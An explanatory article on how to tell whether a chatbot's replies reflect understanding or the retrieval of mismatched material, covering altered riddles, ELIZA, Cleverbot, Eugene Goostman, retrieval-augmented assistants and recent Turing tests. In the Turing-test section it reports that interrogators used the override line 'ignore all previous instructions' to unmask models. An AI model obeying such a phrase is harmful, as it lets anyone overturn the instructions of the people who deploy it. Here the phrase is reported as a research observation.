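# How to tell whether an AI system's conversation reflects understanding or the retrieval of mismatched material

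## What is the difference between understanding a question and matching it to a stored answer?

Nearly all widely used conversational AI systems run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions. Such a system can give a fluent and correct reply because it has worked from what the question says, or because the question resembles others in its training text whose answer happens to fit. The two replies may be identical, so researchers who want to know which process is at work have to find questions for which the two processes would produce different replies.

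In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy is hurt in a car accident with his father and rushed to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, changed the riddle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, which left nothing to solve. They put it to several commercial language models, and some still replied that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. The same team altered a stock case from medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the new version the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal.

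Retrieval means producing a reply by finding stored or memorised material that resembles the question. The material is mismatched when it fits a similar question but not the one asked, and the answer "mother" is a very clear example. A single reply of this kind proves little, because people also miss the change in a riddle they know, and someone who noticed it might suppose that the teller had garbled the story and answer the familiar version.

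### How a language model produces a reply

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Trott gives an example in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, where a model of English should rate "salt and pepper" as more likely than "salt and computer". The simplest models only count how often each word occurs, and slightly better ones count how often one word follows another. Modern models use a neural network, which passes the text through a long series of calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights.

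The network's weights start out random, as the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* explains, and training adjusts them. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next piece and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything that makes a writer likely to continue in a certain way, from tone and mood to knowledge of the world, matters only to the extent that it helps predict the next piece.

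After the first phase of training, a network only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. The second phase, instruction training, makes wordings that suit a dialogue more likely, according to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* (2023). Neither phase grounds the model's statements in evidence, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

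To answer a question, the trained model treats the question as the text so far and computes probabilities for the next piece. The program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In reasoning mode, the model first writes out intermediate steps, which become part of the text from which it predicts its answer. These steps can help it account for a changed detail in the question, but they don't guarantee that it will, because the model generates them by the same prediction process.

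A language model has a "stored answer" only in a loose sense, meaning that training has set its weights so that a certain question makes a certain reply very probable. The model does not look up the reply in a list of questions and answers.

### Three routes to an answer

The crudest form of matching is repeating a stored answer whole. If a riddle appears on many web pages, always with the same answer, a model can memorize both so well that it can produce the full text from the opening words. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40 percent of the words of some popular riddles and asked for the rest. All nine completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word.

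A model can also remember the form of a solution and fill in new details, which is harder to spot. Consider a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. One proof takes the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones and divides by three. No meeting changes the remainder, which is 1 at the start but would be 0 if all the chameleons were the same colour. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changes the 13 to 15. This makes the puzzle easy, because the purple chameleons can pair off with the yellow ones and all turn maroon.

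OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, correctly answered that the chameleons could all become maroon, but its solution was the old proof with the new number in it. The model computed the remainder, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that this outcome was possible. That does not follow, because the outcome could still be impossible for another reason, so the model reached the right answer by luck. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, use "phantom recall" for cases where a model confidently gives a remembered solution that no longer fits.

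The remaining way to answer a question is to work from the relations it states, such as who is whose father or which two colours are equal in number. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who studies what AI models understand, gave the Harvard Gazette an example. When asked how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top, he said, language models answer correctly, although they have presumably never seen the question before. That assumption is the example's weak point, because outsiders can seldom check what a model has seen.

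### Surface patterns and deep ones

The phrase "only pattern matching", which critics often apply to language models, fits all three routes equally well. Recognising a riddle by its wording is matching a pattern, and so is recognising that a puzzle calls for a certain kind of proof or that a sentence says who somebody's father is. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that if patterns may lie at any level of abstraction, practically everything a language model does counts as pattern matching, and the useful question is which patterns it has learned and relies on.

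Surface patterns lie in a text's words, word order and format, while deep patterns lie in its structure and meaning. There is no sharp boundary between them, but the extremes are easy to tell apart. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, gives an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2011 test of common sense. A tree crashes through the roof of a house, the owner has to get "it" repaired, and the test-taker must say what "it" refers to. A reader who pictures the scene will say the roof. But a model could choose the roof just because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021 by giving the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of such sentences. It still picked the expected answer at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing,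 so it must have been using surface patterns.

This result concerns one older model and shows only that surface patterns were sufficient for some of the score. In contrast, Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models in plain English, without sample sentences, so that patterns learned from ordinary text would tend to produce wrong output. The models' output shifted toward what the instructions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, which surface patterns alone do not explain well.

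### A definition that can be tested

Understanding has no agreed definition, but a working one is enough for testing. A system understands a question if its reply is correct and depends on what the question says. Rewording the question should leave the answer the same, while changing a relevant detail should change the answer accordingly.

Erik Arakelyan and colleagues tested the first demand in a 2024 study that Ananya describes. They asked six models whether one sentence implied another, kept the cases the models got right, and then reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. The models changed up to 58 percent of their answers on material from outside the training data. Those models are now old, but the same method can be used on newer ones.

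To meet the second demand, researchers need a matched control, a second question that differs from the test question only in the feature being tested. Fascendini and colleagues built 30 such pairs. In a popular riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and ordinary counting explains it. If a model solves the first and looks for a trick in the second, the topic, length and phrasing can't explain the failure, because both questions share them. The model might still be bad at counting days. Malek and colleagues addressed that kind of doubt with another control, which keeps the logic of the easy question but changes its familiar details, for example by replacing chameleons with fans of three football clubs. A model that can answer about the fans but not about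 the chameleons has the necessary logic and is misled by the resemblance to the famous puzzle.

Controls are even more important because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. Developers gather that text from the web, where most tests are also published. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two standard tests, but companies do not usually disclose enough for anyone to check. A correct answer to a contaminated question is weak evidence of understanding, since the model could have produced it by retrieval. Altering the question makes it possible to tell the two apart again for a while. But Fascendini and colleagues and Malek and colleagues have both put their altered questions online, so later models may have trained on those too.

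### A scope, a passing grade and no ridiculous answers

A definition for single questions does not settle when a system understands a subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose a criterion for that in *Understanding Understanding*. They observe that understanding is always of something in particular, such as arithmetic or magnetism, and that what counts as understanding arithmetic differs between a tenth-grader and a Fields Medal winner. So they begin with a scope, which is a set of questions, including natural rewordings, with a probability for each that can reflect how common or important it is. A scoring function S gives every answer a mark from 0 to 1, and they call an answer that earns 0 "ridiculous".

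Write q for a question drawn at random from the scope and ans(q) for the system's answer. The system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- **Passing grade:** the average of S(q, ans(q)) is at least PG, for example 0.7.
- **Ridiculous answers are rare:** the probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 is at most RID, for example 0.001.

"I don't know" can be graded like any other answer, and its score depends on the question. It may score zero when the question is "What is 1 + 1?" but score highly when the question is whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

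The second condition is needed because an average can hide absurd answers. A system that answers 95 questions in 100 perfectly and the other five ridiculously has an average of 0.95, but those five are stronger evidence against understanding than five ordinary errors would be. Someone working from the question could get a date wrong by a year or make a slip in long division. Naming the mother when the question has just said that the surgeon is the father suggests that the content of the question had no influence on the reply. The correct replies then become suspect too, because the system may have produced them in the same way. Leyton-Brown and Shoham still don't require the rate of absurd answers to be zero. People who understand a subject have odd lapses, and no finite number of questions could establish that a system never will.

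Testing for such a low limit is expensive. After 1,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 10,000, it could be as high as 0.03 percent. If a person judges each answer for ten dollars, those 10,000 answers cost $100,000 to check. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would use fewer questions by asking for explanations, since a system that states its procedure for multiplication has in effect answered every multiplication problem. This works only if the system really used the procedure and would use it every time. According to Ananya, Nouha Dziri's team found that older models reached correct products through incorrect steps.

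The framework also takes the scope and the marks as given, and the verdict depends heavily on both. Suppose altered riddles make up one in ten thousand of the questions people ask. A system could give a ridiculous answer to every one of them and still be well within a limit of one ridiculous answer in a thousand, but the same system would fail if the scope consisted only of altered riddles. In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models passed in narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but not in any substantial subject. Their worked example is a ChatGPT session from November 2023, so their verdict applies to models of that period, though the criterion can be applied to any later model.

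### Two extreme positions

All of this assumes that behaviour can be evidence of understanding, which some people deny. They hold that language models lack something understanding requires, such as a connection between words and the world, so no performance could show that a model understands. Trott calls this position "axiomatic rejection". It has the awkward consequence that any comprehension test a model passes must be a bad one, even if schools and psychologists have long relied on it for people.

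The opposite extreme is what Trott calls the "duck test", the idea that whatever behaves as if it understands probably does understand. It is hard to decide which behaviour to test, how many tests to use and what score to require, given that models may pass a test by a shortcut its designers overlooked. Trott leans towards this side, but wants many different tests and allows that a system may have some parts of understanding and lack others. Leyton-Brown and Shoham go further. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a concept means no more than its practical effects, and conclude that looking inside a system adds nothing to what its answers show.

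The two sides disagree about an imaginary machine that stores the right answer to every question in a given scope, however the question is worded. The machine understands by Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, but not according to anyone who thinks understanding depends on how an answer comes about. Nobody could build such a machine for open conversation, because the possible questions far outnumber the answers that anyone could store. A real system that relies on stored replies will eventually receive a question for which it has none.

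## How does a system that looks up its replies give itself away?

Chatbots that work from stored replies are decades older than language models, and their designers had to decide what the program should do when no stored reply fitted. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s, is usually considered the first. It is simple enough that a person can trace by hand how it turns a user's sentence into a reply. It still runs, and researchers enter it in Turing tests alongside modern models. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and getting the program to run on an emulated computer of the period.

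### ELIZA's rules

ELIZA consists of a program and a script. The script is a list of keywords, each with rules for turning a sentence that contains it into a reply. In the best-known script ELIZA plays a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, puts the largest list he had tried at about 50 keywords. The program handles a sentence as follows:

1. It reads the words from left to right and looks each one up in the keyword list. On the way it swaps "my" for "your", "me" for "you" and so on.
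2. At a comma or full stop it throws part of the text away. If it has already found a keyword, it drops everything that follows, and if not, it drops everything so far.
3. It picks the keyword with the highest rank. In the therapist script "computer" has rank 50, "like" has 10, "my" has 2, and many keywords have none.
4. It tries that keyword's patterns in order until one fits the sentence. The pattern cuts the sentence into pieces.
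5. It puts some of the pieces into a reply template. Most patterns have several templates, and the program uses them in rotation.

Weizenbaum's sample conversation includes the line "My mother takes care of me." After the program swaps the pronouns, this reads "your mother takes care of you". The keyword is "my", and its first pattern matches "your" followed by a word that the script labels as family, with any other words before, between and after them. The sentence fits, leaving "takes care of you" at the end. The pattern has four reply templates. The user's previous sentence, also about the mother, had used "Tell me more about your family", so the program moves on to "Who else in your family" and adds the leftover words, which produces "Who else in your family takes care of you".

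The rules make no use of what "takes care of" means, though a therapist might well ask the same question. If the user had typed "My mother stole a submarine", ELIZA would have asked who else in the family stole a submarine. ELIZA uses the remaining two templates, in script order, for the next two sentences that the family pattern handles: "My father" and "My father is afraid of everybody". Between those two, the user says that ELIZA is like the father in some ways. Because "like" outranks "my", the program asks about the resemblance without mentioning the father.

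If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA can use one of four stock replies, such as "Please go on", or return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, the program saves a reworded copy of that sentence for later. Near the start of the sample conversation, the user says that her boyfriend made her come to the session. At the end she types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. This looks like a therapist's insight and is probably the most impressive reply in the conversation, but the program had only taken the oldest sentence from its saved list.

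Weizenbaum attributed the effect to the psychiatric setting. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The user supplies the understanding, and some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not a person. Weizenbaum thought the right test was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it has been told, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could never work out that a man who says he is not married and later mentions his wife may be divorced or widowed, because it discards almost everything it receives. He also noted that ELIZA was designed to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful system would have to reveal its own.

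### Cleverbot and Eugene Goostman

Unlike ELIZA, whose author wrote its replies in advance, Cleverbot takes its replies from its users. Rollo Carpenter's chatbot went online in 1996 as Jabberwacky. Existor's *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), the company's own account, explains the method by starting with an empty database. The first user types "hello". The program now has one line stored, so it answers "hello". The user types "how are you?", and the program records this as something to say after "hello". By 2016 it was choosing from 279 million stored exchanges. It compares whole lines for similarity rather than searching for keywords, and tries to match the conversation so far to as much as possible of an earlier one.

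The replies are often funny and natural because a person once typed every line. But each line was a reply to somebody else, so it fits the present conversation only as far as the two conversations happen to be alike. Existor admits that Cleverbot can suddenly change topic and forgets names and preferences. Two designers of a rival chatbot wrote in Game Developer that it reuses human remarks "when vaguely appropriate".

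In a 2014 contest, the program Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges while playing a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, Communications of the ACM reports. The character gave judges an excuse for nearly every failure, since a boy of that age writing in a foreign language may make grammatical mistakes, tell bad jokes and not know much. According to the blog post *No, the Turing test has not been passed* (2014), the program used ELIZA's methods: replies triggered by keywords, the judge's own statements with a few words swapped, and vague remarks when all else failed. One of its creators told The Calvert Journal that when the program has no answer, it turns the conversation around by asking a question. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah later studied ten transcripts in which judges had taken Goostman for human, and Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped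 the judges* (2015) describes taking control of the conversation as one of the program's ploys.

### What the transcripts show

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, published an exchange with a web version of the program, and readers added their own in the comments. One reader asked Goostman what you do to add two fractions, and it replied, "I am only 13, so I'm attending school so far." That reply would suit the question "What do you do?", and those words had evidently triggered it. Another reader quoted John von Neumann's remark about getting used to mathematics, and the program gave von Neumann's nationality. In both cases, a few words of the message determined the reply and the rest had no effect.

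Changes of subject are more common. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Goostman replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where Aaronson was from. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and asked about his profession. Aaronson then insisted on a straightforward answer to how many legs an ant has, and got the camel answer again, word for word. A bored teenager might dodge a silly question, but he would be unlikely to repeat the exact same joke about a different animal.

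A program's failure to keep track of earlier turns takes longer to show up, because the user first has to say something worth remembering. One reader told Goostman that he came from the Midwest, and a moment later the program said he still hadn't told it where he lived. Another asked three times for the name of its guinea pig. The program never gave one and instead told more stories about guinea pigs, which by then belonged to two different animal-rights groups. In The Independent's *Turing tested*, a journalist decided after ten exchanges that Goostman had given itself away, when it repeated word for word an earlier question about the journalist's occupation.

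A shifting identity is mainly Cleverbot's problem. Its lines come from millions of people with different names, ages and opinions, and nothing in the matching ensures that two successive replies come from similar people. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that Cleverbot lacked a consistent personality. In one of their examples, someone asks for its favourite island and it replies, "Daniel I like frites." Goostman's creators avoided most of this by writing a single life story for it, that of a boy from Odessa. But when a reader asked it in machine-translated Ukrainian where it lived, it could not understand the question.

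None of this proves that a system looks up its replies. People also dodge questions and forget what they have heard, and the web version of Goostman was probably weaker than the one in the contest. Neural networks can fail in the same ways without storing any replies. The basic version of Meena, a neural network that Adiwardana and colleagues built at Google, began to repeat itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. When one user asked about several cities, Meena kept saying it would love to go to Japan, even after the user accused it of lying. A reply like the one about fractions is better evidence of lookup, because we can name the other question it would have answered correctly.

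### Scoring replies for sense and specificity

Anecdotes can't show whether one chatbot does this more often than another. To compare Meena with other chatbots, Adiwardana and colleagues asked human judges whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. Contradictions, out-of-place remarks and factual errors all counted as not making sense. A chatbot's sensibleness is the percentage of its replies that make sense, its specificity is the percentage that are also specific, and its overall score is the average of the two.

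A chatbot can avoid nonsense by saying very little, so its replies need to be rated for specificity as well as sense. If somebody says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other statements, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific to tennis. GenericBot, built to demonstrate this problem, answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot designed for conversation. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39 percent of DialoGPT's. When the two ratings were averaged, DialoGPT scored 51 percent and GenericBot 35.

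In another part of the study people chatted freely with each system for at least 14 turns. The scores, in percent, were:

| | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 75 | 86 |
| Mitsuku | 72 | 40 | 56 |
| Cleverbot | 68 | 45 | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 57 | 39 | 48 |

The full version of Meena averaged 79. Mitsuku, which had won a well-known chatbot contest five times, made sense more often than Cleverbot but gave vaguer replies.

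Cleverbot's average fell to 44 when the researchers chose the context, using 1,477 openings of one to three turns. In one sample, a speaker has named Fiji as a favourite island and the other asks what is nice about it. Cleverbot replied, "The title is self explanatory." Adiwardana and colleagues suspect that in free conversation Cleverbot could steer towards topics for which it had good lines, and that greetings and goodbyes, which it handles well, made up a good part of a 14-turn chat. Goostman's frequent questions would help it in the same way. A tester who wants to expose a lookup system should therefore choose the topics and stay on them.

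These ratings measure how often a chatbot fails, but they are fairly rough: pairs of judges agreed 76 percent of the time about sense and 66 percent about specificity. The ratings also don't show where a good reply came from. A borrowed line that happens to fit gets full marks, and ELIZA's question about who else takes care of the user presumably would too, since copying the user's words is an easy way to be specific. The fixed openings were mostly small talk and left out arithmetic and the kind of common-sense question that Aaronson used.

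### Assistants that search before they answer

Lookup has returned in a different form. Many current assistants search the web or a collection of documents and give what they find to a language model, which writes the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical version, a program first cuts the documents into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training has adjusted this network so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector p of each passage:

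similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The program selects the few passages with the highest scores, often combines them with the results of a keyword search, and puts them before the question. The language model then continues this combined text as it would any other. Commercial assistants differ in the details, and their makers publish few of them.

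The matching resembles Cleverbot's, but the user no longer sees the stored text. The model writes a new reply that keeps a consistent tone and stays on the subject, so most of the signs in the old transcripts disappear. The retrieved passage may still not fit the question, because a similarity score indicates whether the two are about the same things, but not whether the passage is up to date, was meant seriously, or contains the answer.

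A system that looks up its replies can give itself away by repeating text that matches the question but is useless as an answer. Google's AI Overviews did this in May 2024, when Google began showing these summaries, written by a language model, above the search results of users across the United States. One Overview suggested that someone whose cheese was sliding off the pizza mix some non-toxic glue into the sauce, advice that came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Both texts matched the questions closely, because the joke was about cheese that wouldn't stick and hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks to eat. Google corrected these cases and restricted the use of satire and forum posts, but the same kind of mistake appeared elsewhere a year later.

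*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent of them. Of all the answers, 31 percent had significant sourcing problems, meaning that sources were missing, untraceable or did not support the claim, and 20 percent had significant problems with factual accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, and the other three assistants each had them in less than 25 percent.

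Several of the published examples are clear cases of mismatched material. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical French radio programme as though it were reporting, and Copilot cited a photo gallery that did not address the question. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was and told it to use Yle's material where possible. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and one of its two sources was the Wikipedia article about Yle. That article seems to match the instruction about sources but has nothing to do with the Pope.

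The instruction may have made the answers worse, since every broadcaster asked for its own material even when other sites had better material. The journalists also worked for the organisations whose articles they were checking, and nobody rated answers written by people for comparison. The total is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant does on an ordinary question, though the individual errors are hard to dispute. In the BBC's share of the answers, the proportion with significant problems fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent, but the questions and some of the product versions had changed in between.

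The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU and BBC quote similar figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots left 31 percent of NewsGuard's questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the web. A search nearly always returns something, and a language model can write a confident-sounding paragraph about almost anything it is given. Weizenbaum's complaint that his program concealed its lack of understanding also applies to these assistants.

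Results were better in a more recent test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard built questions around false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Such questions are hard for similarity search because a page that repeats a false story closely matches a question about it, so a system that merely repeated the closest match would have failed. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions were different from those of 2025, so comparing the two studies does not measure improvement.

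### Testing what the passage contributes

An assistant may give a wrong answer because the search found a bad passage, because the model misread a good one, or because the model repeated something from its training instead of using the passage. Someone who controls which passages the model receives can tell these causes apart. Suppose the question is again who the Pope is, the model's training text ends in 2024, and the passage reports the election of Leo XIV in May 2025.

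The simplest test is to remove the passage. If the model now names Francis, the passage must have supplied the correct answer. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have read the passage and already known the answer. Testers therefore prefer recent events or private documents, which cannot have been in the training text.

Testers can also replace the passage with one that contradicts it, such as one that gives the new Pope an invented name. A model that repeats the invented name is taking its answer from the passage, while one that still answers Francis is relying on its training. The EBU and BBC's journalists found what look like natural cases of a model relying on its training. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current Pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald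 Trump's second term as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited was accurate. Following the passage isn't always better, however. An assistant that accepted every planted falsehood would have done terribly in NPR's test. With a contradictory passage, the best reply would mention the conflict.

Another test keeps the good passage and adds an irrelevant one, which should not change the answer. The added passage should resemble the question, like an account of the 2013 election that made Francis Pope, because a report on a football match would be too easy to ignore. If the model switches its answer to Francis, it has matched the topic but overlooked the date. The control is the original prompt with only the good passage.

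All of this presupposes that the good passage really is good. To check, a person reads the question and the passage, without the model's reply, and decides whether the passage is sufficient to answer the question. Comparing that verdict with the reply separates errors of search from errors of reading:

| | Correct reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage is sufficient** | The model may have used the passage | The model misread the passage or ignored it |
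| **Passage is not sufficient** | The model knew the answer from training, or guessed | The model should have said that it couldn't tell |

The bird flu answer belongs at the bottom right, since no article from 2006 could show whether to worry about it in 2025. An answer by Gemini about American tariffs belongs at the top right. It listed fentanyl-related items among the goods subject to tariffs on Canada and Mexico, but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for not stopping the fentanyl trade. The page contained the answer, so a better search would not have helped.

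Outsiders can run only part of this test on a commercial assistant, because they cannot swap the passages it retrieves. They can follow its links and check whether the pages support the reply, as the broadcasters did. But the displayed links may not lead to the passages the model received, and a page that supports a correct answer may have played no part in producing it.

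## What does passing the Turing test show?

A Turing test relies only on conversation, so it requires no access to a system's documents, training text or weights. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, offered it as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering that question from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he asked how well a machine could play the imitation game. Interrogators have since picked language models over real people as the human in more than one version of the game. That is good evidence that the models can imitate people, but much weaker evidence that their replies depend on the content of the questions.

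### Turing's game

In Turing's original game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. His standard was the man's success rate at the same deception, and he did not set a percentage. Later researchers mostly dropped the part about men and women. In the usual version, the interrogator questions two "witnesses", a person and a machine, and both claim to be human.

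Turing wrote in his paper that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about future computers and not a criterion for passing, but people have often used it as one. The organisers of the 2014 contest declared that Eugene Goostman had passed because it had fooled more than 30 percent of the judges. But interrogators who catch a machine two times out of three can evidently tell it from a person. Recent studies count a machine as passing only if interrogators do no better than chance.

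### Why a third participant makes the game harder

In a simpler, two-party form of the test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it was a person or a machine. More than 1.5 million people played an online version with two-minute chats, in which the models played invented characters. According to *Who are you?*, players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of the games against a machine. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites another two-party test, in which interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time and GPT-4o 77 percent.

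These percentages depend on how many machines the players expect to meet. A player who answers "human" every time gives every machine a perfect score, including ELIZA. This can't happen with two witnesses, because the interrogator knows that exactly one is human. The interrogator can also ask both the same question and compare their answers, which is easier than comparing one answer with a general idea of what people say.

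Older models did badly under these conditions. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes a three-party test by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97 percent of cases. It also describes ten games that Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran over WhatsApp, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Ten games is a very small sample, and Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that the model fails the test.

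### The San Diego experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much larger three-party test at the University of California San Diego and released the first results in March 2025. Their participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held both conversations side by side in something like a messaging app for up to five minutes, then chose the witness who seemed human. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the program delayed the machine's replies to allow for typing. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages, so a typical interrogator asked each witness about four questions.

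GPT-4.5 and the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, each took the test with two prompts. The shorter one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The longer one added the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, some interrogators talked to ELIZA or to GPT-4o without the persona.

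A system's win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. If interrogators cannot tell the system from the human, the win rate should be about 50%.

| | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | 254 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 247 |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | 123 |
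| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | 125 |

The study included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were guessing. If bored participants all chose at random, every machine would win 50 percent of the time and seem to pass. ELIZA's win rate of 23 percent rules out that all of them were guessing, but many could have been. If some interrogators guessed and the rest were always right, ELIZA would win half of the guesses, so a 23 percent win rate would mean that 46 percent of the verdicts were guesses. The true share is probably lower, because many of those who picked ELIZA as the human gave a reason, for instance that an AI would not be so rude. Rahimov and colleagues, however, think something is wrong with the set-up if only about three quarters of interrogators can spot a program from the 1960s.

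Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it can make a machine that narrowly fails appear to pass. It cannot raise a win rate to 73%, so GPT-4.5's result is solid. The weakest pass is Llama's among the undergraduates, who chose it as the human in 49 of 108 games. That is fewer than half, but the study counts a system as passing unless its win rate is significantly below 50%, and Llama's was not.

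Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. Over 396 games, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 percent, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Llama's and ELIZA's win rates had been about ten percentage points higher against online participants in the five-minute version. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Even with 15 minutes, interrogators could not reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from a person.

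### What the interrogators asked

In 61 percent of the five-minute games, the interrogator made small talk, asking about the witness's day or job. Half of the games included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 percent, interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13 percent they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather. Only 12 percent of games included any question about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

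Small talk is a poor test of whether a reply depends on the question. A remark about being tired after class fits almost any question about somebody's day, and the interrogator can't check whether it is true. Cleverbot also benefited from this in free conversation.

Interrogators were right most often when they said something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or when they tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Both tactics were rare. They may work because such messages differ from the conversations that training prepared the model for. Or perhaps the people who thought of them were better interrogators and would have been right with other questions too. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since participants chose their own tactics. An experimenter could test this by telling randomly selected interrogators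 to start with gibberish. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because the training text has many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

Interrogators most often cited the witness's style, such as a typo (27 percent), or the flow of the conversation (23 percent) as the reason for their verdict. Many could only report a gut feeling. Verdicts were more accurate when interrogators cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or said that the witness did not know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes like a person rather than by displaying knowledge.

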